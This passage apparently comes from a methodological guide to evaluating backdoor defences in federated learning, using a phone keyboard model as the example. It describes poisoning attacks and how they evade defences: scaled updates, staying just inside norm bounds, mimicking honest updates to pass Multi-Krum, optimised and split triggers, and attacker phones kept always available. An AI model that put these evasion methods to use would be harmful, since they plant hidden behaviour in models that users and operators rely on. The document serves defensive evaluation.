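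Rare participation can't be the whole explanation, though, because the attack failed even at 2%. At that level, about 64% of rounds would contain a malicious user, and the summed weight over the run would be 30, the same as in the typical simulation.

One possible reason is the server's optimiser. Khan and colleagues used FedAdam, which divides each parameter's step by a running measure of how large its recent changes have been. A very large update therefore doesn't produce a proportionally large step, which weakens attacks that rely on scaling. The task and the attack could also matter. The experiment also provides little evidence about backdoors, which don't have to outweigh honest users' updates on ordinary text.

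It does show that a large population is practical to simulate. Only the selected clients train, so going from 100 users to 342,477 takes more storage but no more training time per round. Rounds of 6,500 clients take the most computation. The evaluator can use rounds of 650 and keep the attacker's expected weight the same, but with 0.01% of users compromised, the share of rounds that include an attacker would fall from 48% to about 6%. A few runs with larger rounds would show whether this drop affects the results.

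### Training length, starting point and learning rate

Slow training algorithms give the attacker more rounds. On MNIST, Khan and colleagues compared 2,000 rounds of FedSGD with an efficient FedAvg set-up that needed 50. With 20% of clients malicious, their weight summed over all rounds is 400 for FedSGD and 10 for FedAvg. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a FedSGD update is only one step. The untargeted attack lowered accuracy by 15 points with FedSGD and by two points with FedAvg.

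Long exposure can also matter when only a small fraction of clients is compromised. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran their strongest untargeted attack for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious. Multi-Krum and trimmed mean were unaffected, but accuracy fell by up to five points with the norm bound. This fits how a norm bound works, since it lets a limited amount of poison through each time a malicious client takes part.

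It also matters when the attack starts. BackFed trains its CIFAR-10 model for 2,000 rounds without an attacker, then for another 300 with the defence switched on so that the model can adjust to it, and then starts the attack. Sun and colleagues' analysis of model replacement shows why a late start suits an attacker who scales up their update. After a successful replacement, the new model is the attacker's model plus the honest clients' contributions from that round. Those contributions are close to zero once the model has converged, but early in training they are large and can spoil the backdoor. An operator who keeps updating a finished model should test a late start, and one who trains from scratch should also test an attack that begins in the first round.

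The server's learning rate $\eta$ scales malicious and honest contributions alike. Dao and colleagues found that a higher rate made the fixed-patch backdoor stronger during the attack but made it fade faster afterwards. At a rate of 0.1, the backdoor was slower to establish but lasted longer. They recommend 0.4 to 0.6 as a compromise. The right rate for a test is the one the deployment uses.

Differences in learning rate might also explain why trimmed mean did worse than no defence in the multi-shot test. Under plain averaging, the backdoor peaked at 71% and stayed above 50% for 263 rounds after the attack. Under trimmed mean, it peaked at 95% but lasted only 20 rounds. A higher learning rate would make the backdoor both rise and fade faster. Dao and colleagues set the rate to 0.1 for defences that have such a setting, but basic trimmed mean has none, so it may have run at an effective rate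 of 1. The FEMNIST results fit this explanation less well, because the backdoor lasted about equally long under both rules. It would be worth checking the rates in the benchmark's configuration files before comparing the two rules.

### When phones are available

Simulations with random participation usually make every client equally likely to be picked at any time. Real phones train only when they are idle, charging and on an unmetered network, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes their availability as a daily cycle whose timing and size differ from phone to phone. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), an account of Google's production system, reports four times as many participating devices at the busiest hour as at the quietest, in a mostly American population. Between 6% and 10% of devices dropped out of a round, so the server typically picked 130%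 of the number it needed and discarded the slowest.

The phones available at different hours may also belong to different people. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018), about search suggestions in Gboard, found that the model's loss rose and fell with the time of day. It suggests that a phone charging in the daytime may be an older one with a worn battery. A defence that compares updates with a fixed profile of honest ones could therefore wrongly flag more honest updates at some hours than at others.

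*Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data* (2020) collected a week of charging, network and screen-lock records from 136,000 phones. *Resource-Efficient Federated Learning* (2021) used these records and found that up to 70% of clients were available for less than ten minutes at a time. *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (2026) also used them and found that most clients were available less than 40% of the time. The *FedScale* benchmark (2021) combines the records with measurements of computing and network speed, which differ between devices by a factor of ten or more.

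An attacker can avoid these limits. Suppose 10% of honest phones are available by day and 40% at night, in line with Google's fourfold swing, while the attacker keeps all its phones on chargers so they are always available. If it controls 1% of all phones, it would hold about 9% of the places by day and 2.5% at night. The attacker also gains when the server discards slow phones. If the server picks 1,300 phones to get 1,000 updates and 13 of them are malicious, all 13 can respond immediately, which raises their share from 1% to 1.3%.

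Shejwalkar et al. argue that dropouts don't affect robustness because honest and malicious clients are equally likely to drop out. That is reasonable for random network failures, but they didn't test it, and it doesn't hold for an attacker who keeps their phones plugged in and on a good connection. Neither their experiments nor those of Sun et al., Khan et al. and Dao et al. replay recorded client availability. Dao et al. list clients joining and leaving unpredictably among the conditions their benchmark may not represent. The fairness and efficiency studies that do use the recordings don't test backdoor defences.

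An attack lasting hundreds of rounds can also take less than a day in real time. Google's 2019 system trained a next-word model for 3,000 rounds in five days. At that pace, BackFed's 300-round attack would last twelve hours and could fall within one night. Each malicious client in the benchmark takes part about 30 times in those 300 rounds, whereas a phone limited by Gboard's timer would take part at most once in the twelve hours.

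For the keyboard, the evaluator could run the norm bound and Multi-Krum on the Stack Overflow users with 34 malicious users (0.01%) and again with 3,425 (1%). Honest users would follow the recorded availability patterns, and malicious ones would always be available. A second set of runs with uniform sampling would show how much availability affects the results. Each run should log the number and combined weight of the malicious updates that the server received. Lian and colleagues found that most of the 19 studies they examined report only how many clients the attacker controls. The number of malicious updates can matter more. In one of their tests with scaled updates, a single attacker that attacked four times had an ASR within 6.1 points of that of four attackers.

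## Choosing the attacks

The evaluator next decides what the malicious simulated phones will send. Evaluators often copy an attack from an earlier paper and run it unchanged against every defence. This gives weak evidence that a defence would hold up, because a real attacker may know about the defence and adapt to it.

### What a fixed script can't test

Suppose the server rejects every update longer than 0.50. In the running example, a scripted attacker sends +5.18 in every round, so the server always rejects it and the defence looks perfect. An attacker who knew the limit would send +0.50 instead. The server would accept that, and the model would move in the attacker's direction each round.

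Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector in this way, using untargeted attacks. Their malicious clients estimated the update that FLDetector would predict for them and sent something close to it, deviating about as much as other clients typically do. FLDetector missed some malicious clients in all but one combination of dataset, training method and attacker share, and it also removed honest clients by mistake. On FEMNIST it caught no attackers, but it had also missed them all without the special attack, so that result adds little. By default, the attackers in these experiments also know the honest clients' updates, which an attacker controlling a hijacked phone would not.

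### A set of attacks with a reason for each

No single attack tests everything, so the evaluator needs several, each with a stated purpose. For the keyboard, the set might look like this:

| Attack | What it tests | Version for the keyboard |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | Whether the defence works at all, and whether the set-up reproduces earlier results | A set phrase followed by the attacker's word |
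| Rare natural inputs | Whether the defence relies on honest clients to correct the model | A phrase that few people type, such as the name of a small town |
| Optimised trigger | Whether the defence copes with a trigger fitted to the model's existing weaknesses | A phrase that already nudges the model towards the attacker's word |
| Long-lasting attack | Whether the backdoor survives after the attacker leaves | Any of the above, trained to fade slowly |
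| Adaptive attack | Whether the defence still works once the attacker knows about it | Updates just inside the norm bound, or close to honest ones for Multi-Krum |

Every attack also has to be run without any defence first, to check that it works. In the BackFed benchmark, the distributed attack DBA succeeded only 0.2% of the time on handwritten characters with plain averaging. Its success rate under the seven robust aggregation rules was between 0.1% and 0.3%, but we can't judge the rules from these results because there was no backdoor to stop.

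### Common and rare inputs

The set should include attacks on rare inputs because of a debate in 2019 and 2020 over whether clipping is enough to stop backdoors. Sun and colleagues thought earlier papers had made attacks too easy by assuming that no honest client holds correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs. In a real federation, at least one honest client usually does, and its training works against the backdoor.

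The attacker wanted the model to read the sevens of 30 particular writers, about 300 images, as ones. Other clients could hold those same images with the correct label. Each round used 30 of the 3,383 clients, so if the 30 writers took part like everyone else, one of them would appear about every four rounds. Correctly labelled sevens from other people presumably also helped counter the attack.

The attacker had advantages too. It took part in every round, and it knew the server's limit on update length and trained its backdoor to fit inside it. Averaging over 30 clients divides each update by about 30, so an update of length $M$ can move the model by at most

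$$\frac{M}{30}$$

in one round. That is 0.33 for a limit of 10, 0.17 for a limit of 5 and 0.1 for a limit of 3.

In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so even the strictest of these limits left nearly all honest updates unchanged. A limit of 3 was enough to mitigate the attack, with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 was not enough alone, but adding a small amount of random noise helped. (Anyone repeating the test should check the noise level, because the text gives 0.025 as the variance, while the plot of the results labels it as the standard deviation. If the text is right, the standard deviation is about 0.16, six times as large.) The backdoor also became harder to plant as the number of target writers rose from 10 to 50.

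Sun and colleagues conclude in their abstract that clipping and weak noise mitigate the attacks without hurting overall performance. They are more careful in the body of the paper, where they call clipping a possible defence against "current" attacks and suggest that an attacker who planned across several rounds might do better.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) responded in *Attack of the Tails* with edge-case backdoors. These target inputs that look easy to classify but hardly ever occur in anyone's training or test data, so few honest clients can correct the model. For a model trained on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues give the example of digits from ARDIS, a collection of historical handwriting. They describe two versions of the attack. One keeps the malicious model close enough to the current one to pass a norm bound, and the other also scales up the update. *Attack of the Tails*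 reports that carefully tuned edge-case backdoors worked in image classification, character recognition, text prediction and sentiment analysis.

A norm bound limits how fast the attacker can move the model, but whether the backdoor grows depends on how quickly honest training undoes each step. At 0.1 per round, an attacker could move the model by 10 in 100 rounds if honest training undid none of it. Honest training does counteract a backdoor on ordinary sevens, but does very little against one on rare inputs. This would explain why the norm bound in Lycklama and colleagues' tests protected ordinary sevens but not European-style ones.

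BackFed's figures for rare inputs are consistent with this, but they are harder to interpret because the malicious clients in those tests didn't scale their updates, which left the norm bound little to clip whatever the input. For rare inputs, Dao and colleagues measured a success rate of 46.8% with the bound and 46.6% without it on CIFAR-10, and 93.8% and 91.6% on handwriting. The bound didn't reduce the fixed patch's success rate on handwriting either, which was 66.9% with the bound and 65.2% without it.

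*Attack of the Tails* also contains two theoretical results. The first is that a model robust to backdoors in general would also have to be robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool even a cleanly trained model. Nobody knows how to achieve that. The second is that a detector with realistic computing power is unlikely to find every backdoor. Both results concern the worst case, so a defence could still work for one model against a limited attacker.

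Sreenivasan writes on a personal web page that the paper would "finally conclude the saga". It settles that an attacker can choose inputs for which Sun and colleagues' result offers no reassurance, but it doesn't overturn their result for inputs that are common in honest clients' data. It also can't show which kind of input an attacker on a particular keyboard would want. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, complained that the baselines were limited to Krum and RFA.

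An evaluator can therefore vary how rare the trigger phrase is among honest users. For the keyboard, the evaluator could test the same backdoor with a phrase that no honest user in the simulation types, one that 0.1% type, and one that 5% type. If the norm bound works only for the last, the operator knows that the two rarer phrases remain exposed.

### Optimised triggers

A fixed patch is an arbitrary pattern that the model has to learn from the attacker's data, whereas an optimised trigger is fitted to the model. In A3FL, a malicious client adjusts the patch against the current shared model and passes it to the other malicious clients. In IBA, a small neural network learns to produce the trigger. Dao and colleagues ran both attacks against 13 defences on CIFAR-10, with 10% of clients malicious and random participation. The table shows the backdoor success rate over the last 30 rounds of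 the attack for six of the 13 defences, with plain averaging for comparison.

| Defence | Fixed patch | Rare inputs | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Norm bound | 48.9% | 46.8% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 2.8% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 35.4% | 60.5% | 100% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 58.0% | 99.6% | 100% |
| FLDetector | 51.9% | 41.9% | 93.5% | 100% |
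| BackdoorIndicator | 81.6% | 24.4% | 17.2% | 100% |

Nine of the 13 defences left A3FL with a success rate of at least 90%, and twelve left IBA at 100%. The tables contain exceptions to the paper's claim that these attacks defeat every anomaly filter and reduce detection to near-random levels. BackdoorIndicator, which plants a harmless test task in the model to help expose backdoored updates, held A3FL to 17.2%. Krum held it to 31.9% on CIFAR-10 and 3.4% on handwriting. The paper's text also states that Multi-Krum kept rare inputs below 20%, but the table lists 35.4%.

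Two of these exceptions are less useful than they look. BackdoorIndicator caught 93.5% of A3FL's malicious updates, but only 12.9% of the updates it flagged were malicious. In rounds with at least one attacker, about 15% of updates are malicious on average, so flagging every update would have done as well. In rounds without attackers, it flagged 99.1% of honest updates, and the model's accuracy was 61.3%, well below its accuracy with the other filters. The robust learning rate, which can reverse the server's step for a parameter depending on the signs of the clients' updates, reduced accuracy to 27.9% even without an attack. Krum is the more credible exception, though it did nothing against IBA.

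In the IBA column, the attack succeeded every time, even though Multi-Krum caught 82% of its malicious updates and BackdoorIndicator caught 99%. Dao and colleagues report that an optimised trigger could reach a success rate of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning began. The trigger was partly an adversarial example, exploiting a weakness that the clean model already had. Further optimisation during the attack may have raised the rate to 100% with hardly any help from poisoned updates.

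An optimised trigger may work even on a model that no attacker has touched. If so, no filter on updates could have stopped it, and its success rate is a poor measure of filters. The evaluator should therefore try each optimised trigger on a clean model. Suppose the trigger works 60% of the time there and 65% of the time after an attack with the defence running. The defence has then kept out most of what poisoning could add, but the operator has a separate problem, because anyone with a copy of the model could exploit the trigger without joining the training.

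These attacks also have requirements that a benchmark doesn't show. The malicious clients must share the current trigger in each round, and in IBA each one trains its trigger network until the network works well enough locally. Dao and colleagues point out that this could take longer than a real round allows. A test of a phone deployment should therefore stop the attacker at the server's deadline for the round.

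### Long-lasting and adaptive attacks

Some attacks are designed to make the backdoor survive later training by honest clients. Neurotoxin does this by mainly changing parameters that honest clients rarely update. Chameleon uses images that resemble the poisoned ones to make the backdoor last longer. Such attacks matter for the keyboard, where an attacker may lose control of its phones long before training ends. They matter less in a hospital consortium that trains for ten rounds, because a malicious member can stay to the end.

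Attacks such as Neurotoxin, which target parameters that honest clients rarely update, do not have a dependable advantage. Dao and colleagues found that the advantage depends on whether the malicious clients share one dataset. With different data, the clients select different parameters and end up changing some that honest clients do update. Someone who controls a group of phones could easily copy the same data to all of them, so the shared-data version is the one to test first. Lian and colleagues found that their own adaptation of Neurotoxin did no better than an ordinary single attacker, though they warn that they may have tuned it badly.

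Dao and colleagues remark that rare-input backdoors generally persist longer than fixed patterns. This held on handwriting, where the rare-input backdoor stayed above 50% success for 198 rounds after the attack, compared with 48 for the fixed patch. On CIFAR-10, the rare-input backdoor lasted 0 rounds and the fixed patch 263, but the rare-input backdoor had peaked at only 50.5%, so a very small drop was enough to put it below the threshold.

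An adaptive attack has no fixed form, because it depends on the defence. One general approach, which Zhang and colleagues describe under the name constrain-and-scale, gives the malicious client two goals at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anomaly}}$$

The first term is small when the model does well on both ordinary and poisoned data. The second is small when the update looks normal by whatever measure the defence uses, such as length or distance from other updates. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in the Dirichlet partition. At $\alpha = 1$ the attacker ignores the defence. Lower values make the update harder to spot but usually weaken the backdoor, so the evaluator should try several values and report the most successful one.

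For Multi-Krum on the keyboard, the second term would measure how far the malicious update is from the updates the attacker expects honest phones to send. The attacker can estimate these by training honestly on its own phones' data. For the norm bound, the attacker can stay inside the limit, as Sun and colleagues' attacker did. With about 65 malicious phones in a round, it can also split the malicious change among them. Lian and colleagues list published attacks that shrink each malicious update while keeping the sum unchanged, and recommend testing filters against them.

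A defence that survives one adaptive attack might still fail against an attack that someone else would devise. The report on the test should therefore state how many attack variants the evaluator tried, how much they tuned each one, and whether the evaluator was someone other than the defence's designers.

### The distributed backdoor attack

Xie and colleagues proposed the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) in 2020, and their weak comparison with a single-attacker backdoor influenced the field for years. They split a trigger into four pieces and gave one to each of four malicious clients. The full trigger then activated the backdoor, even though no client had used it in training. They reported that this was more effective, longer-lasting and harder to detect than a single attacker with the whole trigger. Many later attacks built on the idea, and DBA became a standard test for defences.

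Dao and colleagues got the opposite result in BackFed, which tested the split and complete triggers with the same number of pixels and the same share of malicious clients. Under random participation, DBA succeeded 37.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.2% for the fixed patch. They attribute the earlier result to the original experiments placing all the attackers in the same rounds, so the model learned the pieces together. When they forced the attackers to take part together, DBA became stronger and lasted longer.

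Neither comparison isolates the effect of splitting the trigger. Xie and colleagues matched the number of trigger pixels but compared four attackers with one, and four attackers submit more poisoned updates. BackFed keeps the attackers the same, but each of DBA's poisoned images contains only a piece of the trigger. Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of distributed and coordinated backdoors and found none that compared split and complete triggers using the same attackers.

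They then ran that comparison themselves, in 875 paired runs. One version had a single attacker with the full trigger, another had four attackers with the full trigger, and a third had four attackers with a piece each. All three used the same clients, data and random sampling. Ten of the 100 clients took part in each round. The attack lasted 200 rounds and was followed by 100 honest ones. Over the 200 attack rounds, a single attacker takes part about 20 times, and four attackers take part about 80 times in total.

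Adding attackers raised the success rate in every run of every configuration they measured, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. (The largest gains came from 14 attackers.) Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points once both versions had equal tuning. The average differences for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and four attackers show the pattern:

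| Change | End of attack | After 100 honest rounds |
|---|---|---|
| From one attacker to four, full trigger | +35.5 points | +36.0 points |
| From full trigger to pieces, close together | −0.6 points | −9.6 points |
| From full trigger to pieces, in the four corners of the image | +7.1 points | +16.6 points |

Lian and colleagues also recreated the original schedule, with scaled updates sent one after another. After 100 honest rounds, the split trigger's success rate was 8.5 points higher than that of a single attacker who struck once, much as Xie and colleagues had claimed. But the rate for four attackers with the complete trigger was 22.8 points higher, so Xie and colleagues' explanation was mostly wrong.

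Splitting still has some effect, most clearly with the corner layout. There, the split trigger had an advantage on CIFAR-10 with two different networks, on a grey version of CIFAR-10 and on a set of traffic signs. Splitting also made the backdoor harder to remove. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, left the corner version at 58.4% if the attackers had split it and 35.4% if they had not. Splitting doesn't help with the compact layout that Xie and colleagues used and others copied.

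Models trained on a split trigger also unexpectedly learned to respond to single pieces of it. In the median such model, the best single piece worked about 86% as often as the full trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. A defence could therefore disable the full trigger but leave a piece working. This didn't happen in the repairs that Lian and colleagues tested, but confirming that required testing the pieces as well as the full trigger.

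Tuning nearly led to a false conclusion in this study too. On two small networks, splitting the trigger initially appeared to weaken the attack by up to 56 points. The experimenters had chosen the amount of malicious training to suit the complete trigger, and the gap disappeared with more training. Their results cover only patches on images, with five repetitions per setting, and they added the corner tests after seeing the main results. The effect of extra attackers is large and consistent enough to be credible despite these limits, but the corner effect should be tested again independently.

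Their audit of 15 papers that use DBA as a baseline shows that the attack's settings vary widely. Among the papers that give a number, one has four malicious clients out of 40 and another has six out of ten. Only one paper states whether DBA's updates are scaled. One paper deliberately tests a complete trigger with the same number of attackers and three others include such a test incidentally, but none presents it as a comparison with DBA. So "robust to DBA" can mean robust when 10% of clients are malicious or when 60% are, with or without scaling. An evaluator who includes DBA should report the number of malicious clients and whether updates are scaled, add a test of the complete trigger with the same attackers, try the corner layout and measure each piece of the trigger separately.

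The same runs provide useful evidence on the keyboard's two candidate defences, although they used image data. On CIFAR-10, clipping with noise left the complete trigger at 71.5% and the compact split one at 60.7%. Multi-Krum, which was set to assume two malicious clients in every round, reduced them to 9.4% and 3.0%. BackFed gave Multi-Krum the exact number of malicious clients each time, so it is reassuring that the defence can do well without that information.

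### Faults in attack code

An attack that does the wrong thing because of a programming error can make a defence look better or worse than it is. One such error is adding the trigger after normalisation, which Dao and colleagues found in most attack code. To see why this matters, take pixel values $x$ from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and a typical normalisation:

$$x' = \frac{x - 0.5}{0.25}$$

Normalised values then run from −2 to 2. If the code writes a "white" patch as 1 after normalisation, the patch is actually 0.75 on the original 0-to-1 scale, which is light grey. If it writes 3, the patch is 1.25, which is brighter than white, and no camera or image file could produce it. The model may learn such a patch very easily, and a defence that fails against it has failed against an attack that no real attacker could carry out.

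Dao and colleagues also report that A3FL's official code restricts poisoned images to values between −2 and 2, when normalised values should lie between 0 and 1. Whether this is an error depends on the normalisation. With the formula above, −2 to 2 is exactly the range of real pixels, but for images that are only scaled to between 0 and 1, it would allow impossible colours. They say the attack became much weaker after they corrected the range, but give no figure. The evaluator can avoid the question by converting the poisoned images back into ordinary pictures, saving them as files and testing with the reloaded files.

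Attack papers can also implement defences incorrectly. The code for 3DFed, an attack designed to evade several defences, miscalculates a distance that the defence DeepSight needs, so DeepSight misses malicious updates that it might otherwise catch. Neurotoxin's code trains and tests the backdoor on the same data, so the model may score well by memorising particular images. It also tries to make the model misclassify only one class as one other class, while most papers try to make it misclassify every class as the target, so their success rates aren't comparable.

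Careful researchers also make such mistakes. Lian and colleagues disclose that their first version applied the defences to batch-normalisation statistics, which are the running averages a network uses to rescale its internal values. This broke every CIFAR-10 run that used a defence, and they had to repeat those runs. Dao and colleagues warn that their benchmark may contain errors in trigger placement or in the clustering that FLAME depends on.

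A few simple checks would catch most of these faults. Without a defence, the attack should roughly reproduce its published success rate under its published settings. A defence given the attackers' identities should keep the backdoor out, unless the trigger already works on a clean model. With no attackers, the defended model should reach a plausible accuracy. Someone should also inspect the poisoned images or sentences.

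### How much power to give the attacker

Researchers disagree about how strong the simulated attacker should be. Khan and colleagues want adaptive attacks that do as much damage as possible, but object to attackers who control an impractical number of devices. In most of their own experiments, they make 20% of clients malicious so that their results can be compared with earlier work, though they point out that this would mean about 60,000 users in the Stack Overflow data.

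An evaluator can meet both demands by treating the number of phones an attacker controls separately from what the attacker knows. BackFed's attacker controls 10% of clients but doesn't know which defence the server uses. For a keyboard, an attacker seems more likely to know the defence than to control that many phones. Ten per cent of the Portuguese population would be 83,000 phones, whereas learning about a defence may only take reading a paper or examining the app. It therefore makes sense to limit the number of phones to what an attacker could obtain and to assume that it knows the defence. It makes less sense to assume that the attacker knows every honest phone's update, since that would require the same access as the server.

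The strength of the attack can greatly change a defence's result. FLAME let through 84.2% of the fixed-patch attack in BackFed and 27.7% of the complete-trigger attack in Lian and colleagues' study. Both studies used CIFAR-10 with the same type of network, the same number of clients and equally uneven data. But BackFed had ten attackers who poisoned 20 of every 64 images, while Lian and colleagues had four attackers who poisoned five of every 64. The triggers and the amount of malicious training also differed, so we can't tell from the published figures how much each difference contributed.

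For the keyboard, the evaluator could report three settings side by side:

| Setting | Share of phones | What the attacker knows | What the result is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.01% to 1% | The model and its own phones' data | Estimating the risk in this deployment |
| Informed | 0.01% to 1% | Also the defence and its settings | Deciding whether the defence can be public |
| Worst case | 10% | Also the honest updates | Finding where the defence breaks |

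If a defence withstands well-tuned attacks in the worst case, that is strong evidence that it will hold up in the other settings. A defence that fails this test may still be usable, because the deployment may never face such an attacker. If it works only in the expected setting, the operator is relying on secrecy, and the report should say so plainly.

Results for each setting should start with the highest success rate among the attacks, because an attacker can choose whichever works best. An average can hide how well that attack works. On BackFed's handwriting data, the success rate of the five attacks against Krum averaged 40%, but three scored below 4% and two above 96%. The average would mislead an operator who worries about rare inputs.

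A hospital consortium needs different rows. A malicious member probably knows the defence because it runs the same software as everyone else, so the expected and informed settings are the same. The worst case could be two members cooperating on an attack.

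## Measuring what the defence achieves and costs

Every simulated attack produces a curve showing the attack success rate (ASR) in each round of training. Papers usually reduce this curve to a single number, and the choice of number can determine whether a defence looks safe. The evaluator also has to measure how the defence affects ordinary accuracy and honest users, because it can harm both even when nobody attacks.

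### What each number leaves out

In their benchmark, Dao and colleagues describe the attack with three numbers and ordinary accuracy with a fourth.

| Measure | How they calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Average ASR | Mean over the last 30 of the 300 attack rounds | Large swings between rounds |
| Peak ASR | Highest value in any round | How long the peak lasted |
| Lifespan | Rounds after the attack in which the ASR stays above 50% | A backdoor that works 49% of the time |
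| Clean accuracy | Accuracy after training from scratch with the defence on and no attackers | Damage during an attack, and losses for particular users |

These measures can give very different pictures of the same defence, as the results for the robust learning rate on CIFAR-10 show. For each parameter, this rule counts how many clients' updates would raise it and how many would lower it. If the majority is too small, the server moves the parameter the opposite way. Against the fixed patch, the average ASR was 11.3%, lower than for every other aggregation rule except Krum, but the peak was 100% and the lifespan was 97 rounds. Against rare inputs, the average was only 2.8%, with a peak of 100% and a lifespan of 133 rounds. The ASR must therefore have jumped after the attack ended.

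An average attack success rate of 11.3% over 30 rounds could mean that the trigger works on about one image in nine in every round, or that it works on every image in three or four rounds and on none in the rest. In the second case, an operator who released the model after one of those three or four rounds would deploy a backdoor that works on every image.

A broken model can reach a peak ASR of 100% without having a backdoor. If it labels every picture "truck", its ASR is 100% when "truck" is the target class and zero when the target is anything else. The robust learning rate reached only 27.9% clean accuracy without any attack, so its models may have been swinging between labelling everything as one class and labelling everything as another. The clean accuracy at the peak would help to settle this, but the published table doesn't give it. An evaluator can check by counting how often the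 model assigns the target class to the same images without the trigger. If it does so almost as often as with the trigger, the model is broken rather than backdoored.

The time of measurement also matters. Lian and colleagues call success during an attack "exposure" and reserve "persistence" for what remains once only honest clients are training. They ran a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 with four attackers on two schedules, with the same expected number of malicious updates in each:

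| Schedule | ASR at end of attack | ASR after 100 honest rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random participation over 200 rounds | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| Forced participation in each of 20 rounds | 92.0% | 32.0% |

The forced attack looks stronger at the end of the attack and much weaker 100 rounds later. Twelve of the 19 attack studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed don't report any period of honest training after the attack. When a study includes such a period, its length limits the lifespan the study can measure. Dao and colleagues trained for 300 further rounds, so the many lifespans they report as 299 rounds were at least that long.

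Which attack success rate (ASR) to report depends on how the operator releases models. If it trains one model and then stops, the ASR in the last rounds matters most, but an operator who ships new versions throughout training also needs the peak. In either case, the evaluator should publish the whole ASR curve and the share of rounds in which the ASR exceeded a limit set in advance, such as 10%. Peaks are comparable only between runs of the same length, because a longer run has more chances to produce an extreme value.

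### Control runs

A low attack success rate (ASR) under a defence is informative only when compared with other runs. The evaluator needs four kinds of run, all with the same clients and training settings.

| | Defence off | Defence on |
|---|---|---|
| No attackers | Ordinary accuracy, and how often the trigger works without poisoning | Accuracy lost to the defence, and its false alarms |
| Attackers | Whether the attack works at all | The result |

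The runs without attackers matter most for optimised triggers, one of which worked up to 60% of the time in BackFed before any poisoning began. To account for this, the evaluator can calculate how much of the poisoning's effect the defence prevented:

$$\text{share prevented} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{undefended}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{defended}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{undefended}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{clean}}}$$

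In the earlier example, a trigger worked 60% of the time on a clean model and 65% after an attack with the defence in place. If it worked 100% of the time after an attack without the defence, the defence prevented 35 of the 40 points that poisoning would have added, or 87.5%. The attacker should get as much time to optimise the trigger against the clean model as it gets during the attack, or the clean model's figure will be too low. If the denominator, here 40 points, is close to zero, the attack failed without any defence and the formula is meaningless.

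Evaluators should measure clean accuracy by training a model from scratch, as Dao and colleagues do. Many backdoor tests start from an already trained model. In such a test, a defence that rejected every update would score perfectly, because the model would keep its normal accuracy and no poison could enter. Real defences can behave this way in some rounds. In the experiments by Lian and colleagues, FLAME leaves the model unchanged when it finds no valid cluster of updates, and FLTrust does so when it assigns no trust to any client. Evaluators should therefore also log how many rounds leave the model unchanged.

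A defence can noticeably reduce accuracy even in tests that start from a finished model. With four attackers on CIFAR-10, Lian and colleagues measured 81.5% clean accuracy with FLAME, compared with 85.7% in similar runs without a defence. With FLTrust, they measured 86.5%.

All the defences also need equal tuning. Dao and colleagues tried to follow each defence's original settings, which is reasonable for a large benchmark, but those settings were meant for other models and data. The robust learning rate depends heavily on how large a majority it requires. If six clients' updates would raise a parameter, four would lower it and the rule requires at least a seven-to-three majority, the server will lower it even if all ten clients are honest. A poor setting could explain the 27.9% accuracy. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2021) reports that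 the same defence kept accuracy at 88% or 89% on Fashion-MNIST, depending on how uneven the data was. Fashion-MNIST is an easier task, so this comparison doesn't show which setting caused the low accuracy.

Published settings can also fail on the original task. Khan and colleagues couldn't reproduce FedRecover's reported accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with the published learning rate and had to use one ten times higher. An evaluator who had kept the published rate would have blamed the defence for low accuracy caused by the learning rate.

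A fair procedure tries the same number of settings for every defence, including the settings that plain averaging has. Lian and colleagues used one random seed for tuning and reported results only from the other five. (A seed is the starting number from which software generates its random choices.) They also fixed their main settings in a file before the reported runs and published part of the file's digital fingerprint, which makes later changes detectable. An evaluator could do the same when testing the norm bound and Multi-Krum on the keyboard task, and could also use the tuning seeds to choose the strongest attack. Otherwise, an attack may look strongest only because of chance in the final runs.

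### Precision, recall and rare attackers

A filter that discards suspicious updates needs two more measures. Recall is the share of malicious updates that it catches, and precision is the share of flagged updates that really are malicious. Precision depends on how common attackers are. If $\pi$ is the malicious share of updates, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of honest updates that the filter wrongly flags, then

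$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

As an illustration, take an invented filter with a recall of 80% that wrongly flags 5% of honest updates, and apply it to keyboard rounds of 6,500 phones:

| Malicious share | Malicious updates caught per round | Honest updates flagged per round | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 520 | about 293 | 64% |
| 1% | 52 | about 322 | 14% |
| 0.01% | about 0.5 | about 325 | 0.16% |

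The filter is the same in every row, but when only 0.01% of clients are malicious, it discards about 600 honest updates for every malicious one it catches. To reach even 50% precision at that rate, it could flag at most one in 12,500 honest updates. A test with 10% malicious clients can't show whether a filter is that accurate unless the test includes many thousands of honest updates.

Dao and colleagues measured these rates for real filters on CIFAR-10 with 10% of clients malicious. The figures below are for the fixed-patch backdoor.

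| Filter | Precision | Recall | Honest updates flagged in rounds without attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 4.1% | 11.5% | 39.3% |
| FLDetector | 40.0% | 20.0% | 5% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 0% |

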